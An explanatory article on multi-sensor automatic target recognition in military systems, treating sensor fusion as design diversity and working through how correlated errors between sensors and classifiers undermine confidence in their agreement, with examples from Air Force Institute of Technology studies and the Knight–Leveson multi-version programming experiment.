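# Multi-sensor target recognition as a form of design diversity

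## How target recognition combines sensors, and why this is called diversity

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in images or signals from sensors on aircraft, ships, ground vehicles or satellites, and assigns each object to a target or non-target class. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s, largely because sensors produce more data than a radio link can carry or an analyst can watch. Schachter (2020), in *Automatic target recognition*, uses "target" to mean any object of military interest, which can include land mines, roadside bombs and pickup trucks with mounted guns, as well as tanks and warships.

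Many military systems now carry several kinds of sensor, such as cameras, thermal imagers, radars and radio receivers. When these sensors all point to the same answer, people naturally trust it more than they would trust a single sensor. That trust rests on what safety engineers call design diversity, which means using channels built on different principles for the same task so that one fault does not defeat them all. Diversity helps only to the extent that the channels fail separately, and two sensors with different names may still fail together.

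### From detection to declaration

Target recognition is usually divided into stages that come from radar. In 1993 Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed a three-stage system for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image by combining echoes collected along the path of a moving platform. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the stages in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. Pre-screening quickly scans a large scene, discards ground that is clearly empty and keeps regions of interest. Discrimination analyses those regions more closely to separate real objects from false alarms caused by natural clutter. Classification extracts features from what remains, such as the layout of the points that scatter radar waves most strongly, and uses them to assign a category or even a particular model, such as a Boeing 737 rather than an Airbus A330. Recent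 work tends to group pre-screening and discrimination together as "detection".

By 2020, according to Schachter, nearly all ATR systems used neural networks for classification. Developers train such a network on examples that someone has labelled with a class, and the training treats each label as the correct answer. For a new region, the network produces one number per class, which engineers read as an estimated probability, such as 0.9 for a missile launcher and 0.1 for a lorry.

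A person or a program then has to use those numbers to declare the object hostile, friendly or unknown, and other people act on the declaration. In most of the systems Schachter describes, a human still makes the declaration and the software only lightens the operator's work, which is called aided target recognition. He also discusses weapons that detect, classify, track and attack with no human in the loop, and calls ATR their essential component. In such a weapon, a wrong classification can lead directly to an attack.

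Declaration is part of a wider task, combat identification. Clemans (2004), in *An Investigation of the Optimal Sensor Ensemble for Sensor Fusion*, describes combat identification as accurately identifying all the hostile, friendly and neutral entities in the battlespace. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, ties it to the decision to attack, for which the rules of engagement set the required confidence in the identification.

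Clemans lists four kinds of system for the task. In the first, a sensor on a weapon's sight sends an interrogation, and a reply marks the target as friendly. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on aircraft works on the same principle, with a coded reply. In the second, a weapon system broadcasts the position it is about to attack, and friendly units there reply with a warning not to fire. In the third, friendly units report their positions at intervals to a command system. These three kinds depend on cooperation and can only establish that something is friendly. A missing reply doesn't show that an object is hostile, because a civilian lorry would not reply any more than an enemy tank would. The fourth kind, non-cooperative target recognition, which includes ATR, compares the signature an object gives off with a database to infer what the object is. It is the only one of the four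 that can provide positive evidence that an object is hostile.

Even then the evidence is indirect. Farrell describes the classification scheme of Link 16, a military data network, which has three levels: category (air, land, surface), platform (destroyer, fighter) and specific type (F-16, F-18). Classifying an object on these levels does not establish whose it is, because opposing armies can own the same model. In military slang, a hostile object that passes as a friend is a "leaker". Clemans notes that the opposite mistake has no slang name, though it leads to friendly fire. Misidentification, in the sense of declaring a non-target to be a target, covers both that mistake and mistaking a civilian for a target.

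### Four sensors and one vehicle

A sensor's type, which research papers usually call its modality, is defined by what it measures. Suppose an armoured air-defence vehicle with missile rails and a search radar on its roof has driven for an hour and stopped beside a wood.

A visible-light camera measures the light that surfaces reflect. At noon in clear air, its image shows the hull's outline, the rails, the paint and the shadow on the grass, but by midnight an ordinary camera records almost nothing.

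A thermal imager measures the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, so it needs no outside light. How much a surface emits depends on its temperature and its emissivity, which is how readily the material radiates. The vehicle's engine deck, exhaust and running gear appear as bright patches against the cooler trees, and the patches fade over the next hours as the metal cools.

A SAR transmits its own microwaves and measures the strength and delay of the echoes, so it can work at night and in nearly all weather. Zhou and colleagues stress that the way an object scatters microwaves differs from the way it looks in ordinary light, which makes SAR images hard to interpret by eye. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, many of them where metal plates meet at right angles, with a dark radar shadow behind.

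A signals sensor is a passive receiver that identifies an object by the radio or radar signals the object emits. It measures frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses, among other properties, rather than producing a picture. Software then compares these measurements with a library of known transmitters. While the search radar on the vehicle's roof is running, a match may identify the exact radar model. If the crew switches the radar off and doesn't use the radio, the receiver has nothing to measure.

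Four results of this kind support one another only if they concern the same object. Deciding whether they do is called association. It can go wrong because a receiver may give little more than a direction and because the sensors rarely observe at the same moment. Farrell describes a case in which analysts link a piece of evidence to an adversary's track, which then becomes entangled with a civilian platform's track. The analysts can no longer tell for certain from the evidence which of the two is the adversary.

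The sensors also tend to work in sequence. If an object is still unknown after a first analysis, Clemans writes, collection managers can direct a complementary sensor at it to raise the analyst's confidence. Cueing means using one sensor's detection to decide where to point another. In the example, the receiver might detect the search radar first, then the SAR might image the edge of the wood, and finally the camera might be aimed at one bright cluster.

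### Where the data come together

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one detection, track or identification, and engineers can do it at three levels. Data-level fusion combines the raw measurements. Feature-level fusion first reduces each sensor's data to features, which in current systems are mostly patterns that a neural network has learned, and then passes the combined features to one classifier. Decision-level fusion gives each sensor its own classifier and combines only their outputs, for instance by majority vote.

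Early combination can reveal things that no single sensor's data would. *Multi-Sensor Multi-Target Data Fusion, Tracking and Identification Techniques* (1996), from NATO's aerospace research advisory group AGARD, gives an example from farming: the ratio of two overhead images taken in different bands of light shows crop conditions with much higher contrast than either image alone. A military counterpart pairs an infrared detector with a short-wavelength radar and makes each one's detection threshold depend on the other's output. Operational ATR systems typically combine their sensors later, at the feature or decision level, according to IEEE's overview *Target recognition*.

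At the decision level, three sensors that each report "hostile" or "friendly" can produce eight patterns of output. A fusion rule lists the patterns that count as hostile, so there are 256 possible rules. A commander who most fears killing friends or civilians can require all three sensors to report "hostile", while one who most fears missing an attacker can accept a single "hostile" report. To compare the rules, an analyst needs the probability of each pattern for a hostile object and for a friendly one. Two of the three fusion methods that Clemans tests assume independent sensors, which lets the analyst calculate these probabilities by multiplying those of the individual sensors.

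### Redundancy and diversity

Design diversity developed in software and in safety systems, where engineers had long relied on spare copies. A second pump helps because pumps wear out one at a time. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program that has failed once on a particular input will fail on it again whenever exactly the same circumstances return, until someone removes the fault. A second copy of the program therefore gives no protection on that input. Engineers also faced strict reliability targets. For software that flies an airliner, the rules are usually interpreted as allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour.

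One remedy was to have separate teams write different programs for the same job. Electropedia's *N-version programming* (2015), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines the technique as running at least three diverse versions in parallel, with a voter selecting the output on which the majority agree. It is used mainly in avionics and process control. Littlewood and colleagues report clear evidence that this kind of diversity gives some gain over a single version, but no agreement on how large the gain is. Researchers had already found that they could not assume the versions failed independently.

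Nuclear regulators ran into the same difficulty with the systems that shut a reactor down in an emergency. According to Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), engineers working with older analogue equipment could usually assume that any failure common to several channels would come from slow processes such as corrosion. With software, they could no longer assume this. In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a requirement for cases where a common failure could disable a safety function. The applicant must provide a diverse means of performing either the same function or a different one, with a documented basis for believing that the same failure is unlikely to affect the diverse means. Documenting that basis is the demanding part, and it is easy to omit when another field adopts the term "diversity".

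A Canadian draft guide lists "independent and diverse sensors" among the defences against common software failure, along with diversity of function and timing. The US National Academies describe the guide in a comparison of national approaches to digital controls in nuclear plants.

In target recognition, redundancy, algorithm diversity and sensor diversity protect against different faults, so it helps to distinguish them. Two identical cameras side by side provide redundancy. If one lens cracks, the other camera still works, but thick fog ruins both images. The fog is a common cause, meaning a single condition, fault or deception that makes several channels fail together. *Sensitivity and importance measure analyses*, a study of digital reactor controls, notes that redundant designs are more prone to such failures, and that diversity can reduce them but makes the plant more complex and possibly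 more expensive.

Using two classifiers of different design on the same image is called algorithm diversity. One classifier may lack a flaw that the other has, but if glare has washed out the image, both have to work from the same degraded pixels. Sensor diversity uses different sensors, such as a camera and a radar aimed at the same vehicle. Their measurements differ, and glare that spoils the camera image does not affect the radar echoes.

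### The case for trusting agreement

Schachter recommends sensor fusion partly by analogy with predators, most of which combine sight with hearing, smell or some other sense, and he draws the lesson that a mix of diverse sensors works better than a single type. That is a claim about performance, and it can be true even if the sensors often make the same mistakes. Treating their agreement as independent confirmation takes a longer argument, with five premises:

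1. The sensors measure different physical properties. Reflected light, emitted heat, microwave echoes and the object's own transmissions are separate quantities.
2. They therefore find different cases hard. Darkness defeats an ordinary camera and leaves a radar unaffected; radio silence defeats a signals sensor and makes no difference to a thermal imager.
3. Their errors are therefore close to independent. Once the true class of the object is fixed, an error by one sensor tells an analyst almost nothing about whether another has erred, so that two sensors which each mistake one lorry in a hundred for a launcher would both do so for only about one lorry in ten thousand.
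4. A deceiver must defeat each sensor separately. Spoofing, the deliberate creation of false sensor evidence, would take one trick for the camera, another for the thermal imager and others again for the radar and the receiver.
5. Cueing, fusion and training preserve this separation. Nothing in the way engineers connect the sensors, combine their outputs or label their training examples ties the errors together again.

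Hence, when the sensors agree, their agreement is strong evidence that the identification is right.

Premise 1 is a physical claim about what the instruments measure, premise 2 is about which scenes and objects cause problems, and premise 3 is a statistical claim about how often the errors coincide. Each inference from one premise to the next is therefore a testable claim.

Premise 4 needs separate support because an opponent, unlike the weather, chooses the conditions. AGARD provides some physical evidence for it. A coating with low emissivity reduces a vehicle's infrared signature, but it also has higher reflectivity, so it strengthens the return to a laser that illuminates the vehicle in the same band. AGARD also suggests that if the radar detects a fast object and the infrared sensor finds no matching heat, the mismatch might indicate a countermeasure or a false alarm. The argument from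 diversity relies on both being unlikely when the sensors agree.

Premise 5 concerns the system as built. Two sensors could satisfy every other premise on separate test ranges and still make errors together in service if one sensor's output determines where the other is pointed, or if both were trained to recognize classes from the same incorrect labels.

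## What independent evidence means and how to measure it

Premise 3 of the argument from diversity is a claim about what statisticians call conditional independence: among objects of the same true class, the output of one sensor gives no information about the output of the other. Take only the non-targets. If a camera and its classifier falsely flag 5% of them, and the camera's errors are independent of a radar's in this sense, then the camera will also flag 5% of the non-targets that the radar has already flagged. Venzin (2012), in *Quantifying Performance Bias in Label Fusion*, gives the condition as a product. With the vertical bar meaning "given", it is:

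P(both flag | class) = P(first flags | class) × P(second flags | class)

The product has to hold among targets and, separately, among non-targets. It doesn't have to hold over all objects together, and for useful sensors it won't. Suppose 1 object in 100 is a target, and each sensor detects 90% of targets and falsely flags 5% of non-targets. Each sensor then flags 5.85% of all objects. Even if the errors are independent within each class, the second sensor will flag about 18% of the objects that the first has flagged, because targets are much more common among those objects than among all objects. That dependence is desirable, since it comes from both sensors working. The harmful dependence is what remains within each true class.

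Separate hardware doesn't guarantee independent evidence. A cracked camera lens won't stop the radar from working, but both classifiers may still mistake the same tractor for a launcher. Researchers who studied programs written by different teams for the same job found that separate development doesn't guarantee independence either.

Frequent agreement is the most tempting of these signs, but it is a poor measure of whether the sensors' errors are independent. In the example above, two sensors with independent errors agree on about 90% of all objects, mostly because both correctly ignore non-targets. If their errors are moderately correlated (0.3, on the scale explained below), agreement rises only to about 93%, but the sensors falsely flag the same non-target nearly seven times as often.

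The two classifiers must also share a definition of "target". Venzin distinguishes fusing classifiers built for one common target class from fusing classifiers built for different classes, which may be disjoint, overlapping or nested. A receiver that matches a type of search radar and a SAR classifier trained on missile launchers might both output "target" for the same vehicle. Combining their rates as though they shared a class biases the predicted performance, regardless of how correlated their errors are.

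### What a second detection adds

Bayes' rule gives the value of each detection, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that an object is a target divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after both detections = odds before × likelihood ratio of sensor 1 × likelihood ratio of sensor 2

A sensor's likelihood ratio is the share of targets it flags divided by the share of non-targets it flags. Here that is 0.90/0.05, or 18, for each sensor. With 1 target per 100 objects, the odds start at 1 to 99. One detection raises them to 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15%. The probability is still low because non-targets are so common that 5% of them outnumber the targets. A second detection raises the odds to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%.

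Multiplying by 18 a second time is valid only if the sensors are conditionally independent. Otherwise, the analyst needs a different ratio for the second sensor, calculated only from objects the first sensor has flagged.

To see how different that ratio can be, let p be the false-alarm rate of both sensors, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors on non-targets. A value of 0 means no correlation, and a value of 1 means that the two sensors always flag the same non-targets. Score each non-target 1 if a sensor flags it and 0 if not. Each sensor's scores have mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the covariance between the two sets of scores is the joint false-alarm rate minus p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so rearranging gives:

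joint false-alarm rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 5% and ρ is 0, both sensors flag the same 0.25% of non-targets. If ρ is 0.3, that rises to 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or 1.675%. By the same formula, two sensors that each detect 90% of targets will both detect the same 81% if their hits are independent, and the same 83.7% if the correlation is 0.3. The table applies these rates to 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are targets.

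| | One sensor flags | Both flag, independent errors | Both flag, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 900 | 810 | 837 |
| Targets missed | 100 | 190 | 163 |
| Non-targets flagged | 4,950 | about 248 | about 1,658 |
| Chance that a flagged object is a target | about 15% | about 77% | about 34% |

So a correlation of 0.3 is enough to make a double detection probably wrong instead of probably right. It is still stronger evidence of a target than a single detection, but not by much. Among objects that the first sensor flagged, the second now flags 93% of the targets and 33.5% of the non-targets, so its likelihood ratio drops from 18 to about 2.8.

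The 0.3 is only an illustration, and much smaller correlations matter too. At ρ = 0.05, which many analysts would dismiss as negligible, the joint false-alarm rate almost doubles and the 77% falls to 63%. This happens because p² is tiny when p is small, so the term with ρ in it soon exceeds it as ρ grows.

Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of better sensors. Cutting each sensor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% reduces the joint rate 25-fold if the errors are independent, but only about 5.5-fold if ρ stays at 0.3. In premise 3, each of the two sensors mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher. With ρ at 0.3, both would mistake the same lorry for a launcher in about one case in 325, rather than the one in ten thousand given in the premise.

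Correlation can in principle be negative, with each sensor tending to be right where the other is wrong. There is little room for this when errors are rare. The joint rate can't fall below zero, so two sensors with 5% false-alarm rates can't have a correlation below about −0.05. (If the sensors have different rates p and q, pq replaces p², and the square root of p(1 − p)q(1 − q) replaces p(1 − p).)

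### Requiring agreement costs detections

The cautious policy, which engineers call the AND rule, requires every sensor to flag the object. In the table, one sensor misses 100 of the 1,000 targets, while the AND rule misses 190 if the sensors are independent. If the sensors are correlated, the rule misses 163, because they tend to miss the same targets.

The OR rule requires only one detection. If the errors are independent, it finds 990 of the 1,000 targets but also falsely flags 9.75% of non-targets.

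Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but it also reduces detections. An operator could also cut false alarms by making a single sensor's threshold stricter, so comparing the pair with one sensor at its usual setting overstates the pair's advantage. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting the share of targets detected against the share of non-targets falsely flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

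If the sensor's scores for targets and for non-targets follow two normal distributions of equal spread, tightening its threshold until it falsely flags only 0.25% of non-targets would leave it detecting about 55% of targets. The independent pair detects 81% at that false-alarm rate. The correlated pair detects 83.7% at a false-alarm rate of 1.675%, where the single sensor would detect about 79%. Correlation therefore removes most of the second sensor's benefit, and a stricter threshold on the first would provide much of what remains.

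### The Air Force Institute of Technology studies

A group at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, worked on this practical problem for more than a decade. *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation, Autocorrelation, and Sample Size* (Leap, 2004) cites Air Force guidance that warns against striking a target on intelligence from a single source. A second source satisfies the wording of that guidance even if its errors are not independent of the first source's.

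Developers also had a financial reason to assume independence. If they could calculate a fused system's performance from tests of its parts, they would not have to test the whole system again. Schubert (2005), in *Quantifying Correlation and Its Effects on System Performance in Classifier Fusion*, gives this saving as a reason for combining ROC curves mathematically, but warns that the combined curve may be inaccurate if nobody has measured the correlation. According to Schubert, Oxley and Bauer (2005), in *The Inclusion of Correlation Effects in the Performance of Multiple Sensor and Classifier Systems*, researchers usually assume that the target recognition classifiers they fuse are independent. Schubert, Leap and colleagues (2004), in *Quantifying the correlation effects of fused classifiers*, state that this assumption leads to overestimates of the fused system's performance if the classifiers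 are correlated.

Schubert's remedy was a formula for the correlation between two classifiers and a correlation-adjusted ROC curve for the fused system. As in the worked example, an analyst takes the two sensors' hit rates and false-alarm rates and corrects the joint rates for correlation, but repeats this for each pair of thresholds and plots the results. In *The effects of correlation on the performance of ATR systems*, Schubert, Thorsen and Oxley (2009) derived exact curves for the AND and OR rules, rather than bounds alone. The adjustment is easy if the correlation is known, but the formulas don't provide its value for a particular camera and radar.

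Other members of the group ran experiments in which they set the correlation themselves. In *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation in Sensor Fusion*, Storm (2003) began building a synthetic test environment and examined three fusion methods under various levels of correlation. Storm also compared training the fusion on a common dataset with training it on an independent one.

Clemans continued this work with data simulated in Matlab. To represent three sensors, Clemans gave each of three differently designed classifiers its own pair of features. The features within a pair were independent, but features in different pairs were correlated at levels from 0 to 0.9. Clemans then combined the classifiers using three fusion methods and measured how many targets the combined classifiers detected at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

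The results depended on the layout of the data. In the simplest layout, where all three classifiers were reasonably good, one method arrived at a majority vote. Averaged over the correlation levels, the vote beat the best single classifier by about ten percent, the largest gain in any of the experiments. Clemans attributes this gain to the classifiers making slightly different errors, since a majority vote corrects an error that only one of them makes. The gain shrank as the correlation rose.

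When all the classifiers were poor, no fusion method helped much. When one was poor and the others good, fusion mostly limited the damage. Combinations that included a classifier with a detection rate of about 10% on its own still detected at least 57% of targets. Clemans concludes that fusion doesn't greatly improve on the best single classifier, and that its main use is to protect against bad ones. That protection is useful, but the benefit is much smaller than the rise from 15% to 77% expected if the classifiers were independent.

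When Leap tested two classifiers at a time, the probability of misclassification in one simulated problem rose with correlation until the correlation reached 0.84, then fell steeply. At 0.99 it was lower than with no correlation.

This can happen because correlated noise is partly predictable. If the same disturbance pushes two measurements up or down together, and the classes differ mainly in one of them, a classifier that has both can subtract one from the other and remove much of the disturbance. An analyst who receives only two "hostile" labels can't do this, because it requires the measurements themselves. Leap's most successful method overall was a single network that took in all the features directly, rather than the outputs of separate classifiers. *An investigation of the effects of correlation and autocorrelation on classifier fusion* (Leap, Clemans and colleagues, 2008), a later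 journal article, took up both lines of work.

Both theses describe fusion methods that assume independence as robust to correlation. Leap found them the least sensitive to it of all the methods, although one of the others always outperformed them. There are two reasons to be cautious about using these findings to justify assuming independence.

First, Clemans and Leap varied the correlation between features, not the correlation between errors (ρ in the formula above). Suppose two normally distributed measurements have a correlation of 0.3, and each sensor wrongly flags the 5% of non-targets with the highest measurements. Both sensors will then flag the same non-target about 0.7% of the time, which corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.1. To produce an error correlation of 0.3, the measurements would need a correlation of a little over 0.6. A fusion method that is little affected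 by moderate feature correlation may therefore have been tested against only slight error correlation.

Second, a method can choose the right class even when its estimate of its own reliability is badly wrong. In *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006) at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used simulated radar measurements to tell a cone, roughly the shape of a warhead, from a cylinder, roughly the shape of a control module that flies alongside it. The viewing angle affected several radar features at once, so the features were correlated even for a single type of object. A probability network that included the viewing angle did better than one that ignored it, though both separated the two shapes accurately. Maurer and colleagues add that networks assuming independence often outperform more complex ones.

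Such results are possible because choosing between two classes only requires ranking the right one higher. In the worked example, an analyst who wrongly assumes independence will still correctly rank an object with two detections above an object with one, but will report 77% confidence when the correct figure is 34%. This overconfidence is dangerous if the rules of engagement require a stated level of confidence before an attack.

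All of this work is older, and Storm, Clemans and Leap used synthetic data. Leap calls the fabricated data the biggest shortcoming of the research, and Clemans says the next logical step is to use real sensor data. Their experiments show how correlation can change the result of fusion, but not how strongly the errors of a fielded thermal imager and a fielded radar are correlated. No simulation can show that, because the experimenter chooses the correlation beforehand.

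### Measuring joint errors

To find the correlation for real sensors, testers need paired trials, in which both sensors observe the same objects under the same conditions. Each object falls into one of four groups: both sensors right, only the first wrong, only the second wrong, or both wrong. Testers must count the objects in each group separately for targets and non-targets, and they must learn each object's true class from a source other than the sensors. A wrong label in the test set will put an object in the wrong group.

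A large correlation shows up quickly in such a trial. Suppose each sensor falsely flags 100 of 2,000 non-targets. Both sensors should flag about 5 of the same objects if their errors are independent, but about 33 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Demonstrating that joint errors are very rare takes far more work. If the true joint rate is r, the chance of seeing no joint error in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. If testers observe no joint errors, they need about 1,200 trials on non-targets to show that the joint rate is below 0.25%, the rate expected under independence in the worked example, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%, the one lorry in ten thousand of premise 3.

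Those numbers assume a run with no joint errors, which even good sensors will often fail to achieve. A pair with a true joint error rate of 0.25% will average three joint errors in 1,200 trials and will have none only one time in twenty. Even a pair with a rate five times lower, 0.05%, will have none only about 55% of the time. Each joint error raises the number of trials needed to establish the same bound.

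The trials should also cover the conditions in which the sensors will operate, with results reported for each, since a condition that is hard for both sensors can create correlation by itself. This again multiplies the number of trials needed. If testers spread 1,200 trials evenly over six combinations of weather and terrain, each combination gets 200. Even if the sensors never fail together in those 200 trials, the result shows only that the joint failure rate for that combination is below about 1.5%, which is six times the rate the testers set out to rule out. Pooling the results into a single figure hides this weaker bound, and it may also hide a combination in which the sensors nearly always fail together.

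Paired data are hard to produce even in simulation. Maurer and colleagues wanted matching infrared and radar measurements of the same missile engagement, but the simulations that generate such data use a wide range of models. The researchers described making the outputs correspond as a significant logistics problem. They succeeded for simple near-term threats but expected the available models to be inadequate for more advanced ones.

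Given these difficulties, developers understandably test each sensor separately and multiply the results, but multiplying assumes the independence that the test was supposed to show. If separate trials find a 5% false-alarm rate for each sensor, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. At 5%, both sensors flag exactly the same non-targets and the second one filters out nothing. Multiplying gives 0.25%, even if the true correlation is 0.3 or 1. More trials of each sensor on its own would make the two 5% figures more precise but would not narrow the range of possible joint rates.

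Fitch, Oxley and Schubert Kabban (2015), in *Optimal Fusion Rules for Label Fusion of Dependent Classification Systems*, offer a way to reduce the testing without skipping it. For each combination of outputs and each true class, they divide the joint rate by the product of the separate rates. Independence predicts a ratio of 1. In the worked example with ρ at 0.3, the ratio is 6.7 for joint false alarms but only 1.03 for joint hits, which is why the double detection loses its value.

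Estimating these ratios requires measured results from the actual fused system under one fusion rule. The ratios can then be used to predict performance under other rules, so one round of joint testing can serve many designs.

The paper's example uses invented distributions and two classifiers working on the same sensor's data, so it doesn't measure any real pair of sensor types. It does show that assuming independence can make a fusion rule's expected cost, which weights each kind of misclassification by its severity, come out too low or too high. For the best rule, the expected cost was 0.232 assuming independence and 0.241 accounting for dependence, an understatement of about 4%. (The paper puts the gap at almost 10%, which its own figures don't support.) For another rule, assuming independence gave 0.365 instead of 0.420, and for a third it gave 0.487 instead of 0.375. A designer who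 assumes independence can therefore misjudge both how the rules compare and how well the chosen one will work.

### The effective number of sensors

Engineers sometimes summarize correlation by asking how many independent sensors a group is worth. If n measurements have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

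independent measurements. Four sensors with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 4/1.9, or about 2.1. Adding more sensors of the same kind helps less and less, and the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is about 3.3.

The formula suits tasks such as averaging four estimates of a vehicle's position. It is also useful for planning the paired trials, because repeated images of one vehicle are correlated measurements too. Leap notes that successive observations of a target may not be independent, in which case they carry less new information. Suppose testers collect 1,200 paired images by photographing 100 vehicles 12 times each, and the results for the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5. Each set of 12 is equivalent to about 1.8 independent trials, so the collection is equivalent to roughly 185, far fewer than the 1,200 that the bound requires.

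The effective number doesn't give the chance that several sensors are all wrong together. If two sensors each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and their correlation is 0.3, the joint-error formula gives a joint false-alarm rate of 1.675%. Their effective number is about 1.54, and raising 0.05 to that power gives only about 1.0%. The effective number also describes only random scatter around the true value. If a decoy shifts all four sensors' measurements by the same amount, their average is wrong by that amount, and adding more sensors with the same shift doesn't reduce the error.

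With three or more sensors, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the sensors are wrong together. Suppose three sensors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and each pair has a correlation of 0.3. Any two of them then both flag 1.675% of non-targets. The share that all three flag could be anything from zero, if no more than two sensors flag the same non-target, to 1.675%, if the third sensor flags every non-target that the other two flag. If the sensors were independent, it would be 0.0125%. Testing the sensors two at a time can't distinguish these cases, so a claim about three sensors agreeing needs trials in which all three observe the same objects.

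## Which conditions are hard for several sensors at once

Premise 2 of the argument from diversity is that different sensors find different cases hard. Premise 3 is that their errors are therefore close to independent. This inference fails if some cases are hard for all the sensors, even if most are hard for only one. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this problem in the 1980s while studying whether programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

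### Why separate development is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a probability model of programs that fail together. The model treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write for the same job. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x.

Suppose two teams work in complete isolation, so that their programs are two independent draws. On a given input x, the chance that both programs fail is θ(x)². Nobody knows which input will come next, however, so the joint failure rate in service is the average of θ² over all inputs:

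joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the teams never communicated. If the first program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too.

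Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with five inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four make up the remaining 1%, and a randomly chosen program has a 10%, 60%, 70% and 30% chance of failing on them, respectively. Overall, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but the true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

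The same reasoning applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a model that Hughes published in 1987, which uses operating environments in place of inputs. The paper gives the example of two emergency cooling pumps. Suppose each pump fails to start on 10% of occasions. If the chance of failure is 10% in every environment, both pumps fail on 1% of occasions. If instead every pump fails in one environment in ten and none fails in the other nine, both pumps fail on 10% of occasions, and the second pump adds no protection. Tests of a single pump would give the same 10% in both situations.

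For a sensor, the "input" is everything that affects the measurement: the object, its surroundings, the weather, the time of day and the viewing angle. The sensor's difficulty function gives, for each input, the probability that a sensor of that kind, with its classifier, is wrong.

These models describe systems that fail only if both channels fail. They fit the AND rule when the object is a non-target and the OR rule when it is a target.

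### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known experiment on this question is Knight and Leveson's, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write software for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, decide whether they came from a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor.

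The students worked from a single specification and had instructions not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random test cases. They recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from that of a carefully checked reference program.

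The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their published rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million tests, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 tests in total, so if the failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test.

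Many of the common faults came from similar mistakes in geometry. The programs had to check whether three radar points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason. Another failed 37 times, and whenever it failed, so did the first.

A shared mistake did not always lead to shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Their programs each failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but two or more failed on the same test only eight times.

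Systems with different faults can also fail at the same time. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives an example from a later NASA experiment on inertial guidance. Two programs had different faults in the module that identifies broken sensors. Both faults were likely to show when a sensor's status changed, so the programs tended to fail together. An engineer who checks only that two classifiers have different weaknesses could miss a condition that exposes both.

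Critics disputed the Knight–Leveson result, partly because the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson had already noted in the original paper that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some supporters of multi-version programming of misdescribing their work.

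Bishop argues that the experiment may be close to a worst case because the launch program combined many conditions with OR logic, in which one true condition makes the result true. A wrong value for one condition therefore has no visible effect unless all the others are false. Since both programs receive the same data, their hidden errors become visible on the same tests. According to Bishop, this can make joint failures ten or a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts, even if the underlying errors are independent.

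The size of the effect is more in doubt than its existence. The NASA guidance programs had little scope for such masking, yet the average group of three programs still failed only four times less often than a single program. Bishop attributes this mainly to near-identical faults, which came from misunderstandings of the specification or the problem.

Diversity still helped in the Knight–Leveson experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that when the researchers combined the programs in threes with a majority vote, the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an average gain doesn't establish how reliable a particular combination of programs or sensors is.

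### Channels that find different cases hard

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that both teams find the same inputs difficult. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. A larger difference might do more. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to channels produced by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. In the version that Littlewood and colleagues give:

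joint failure rate = average of θ₁ × average of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would.

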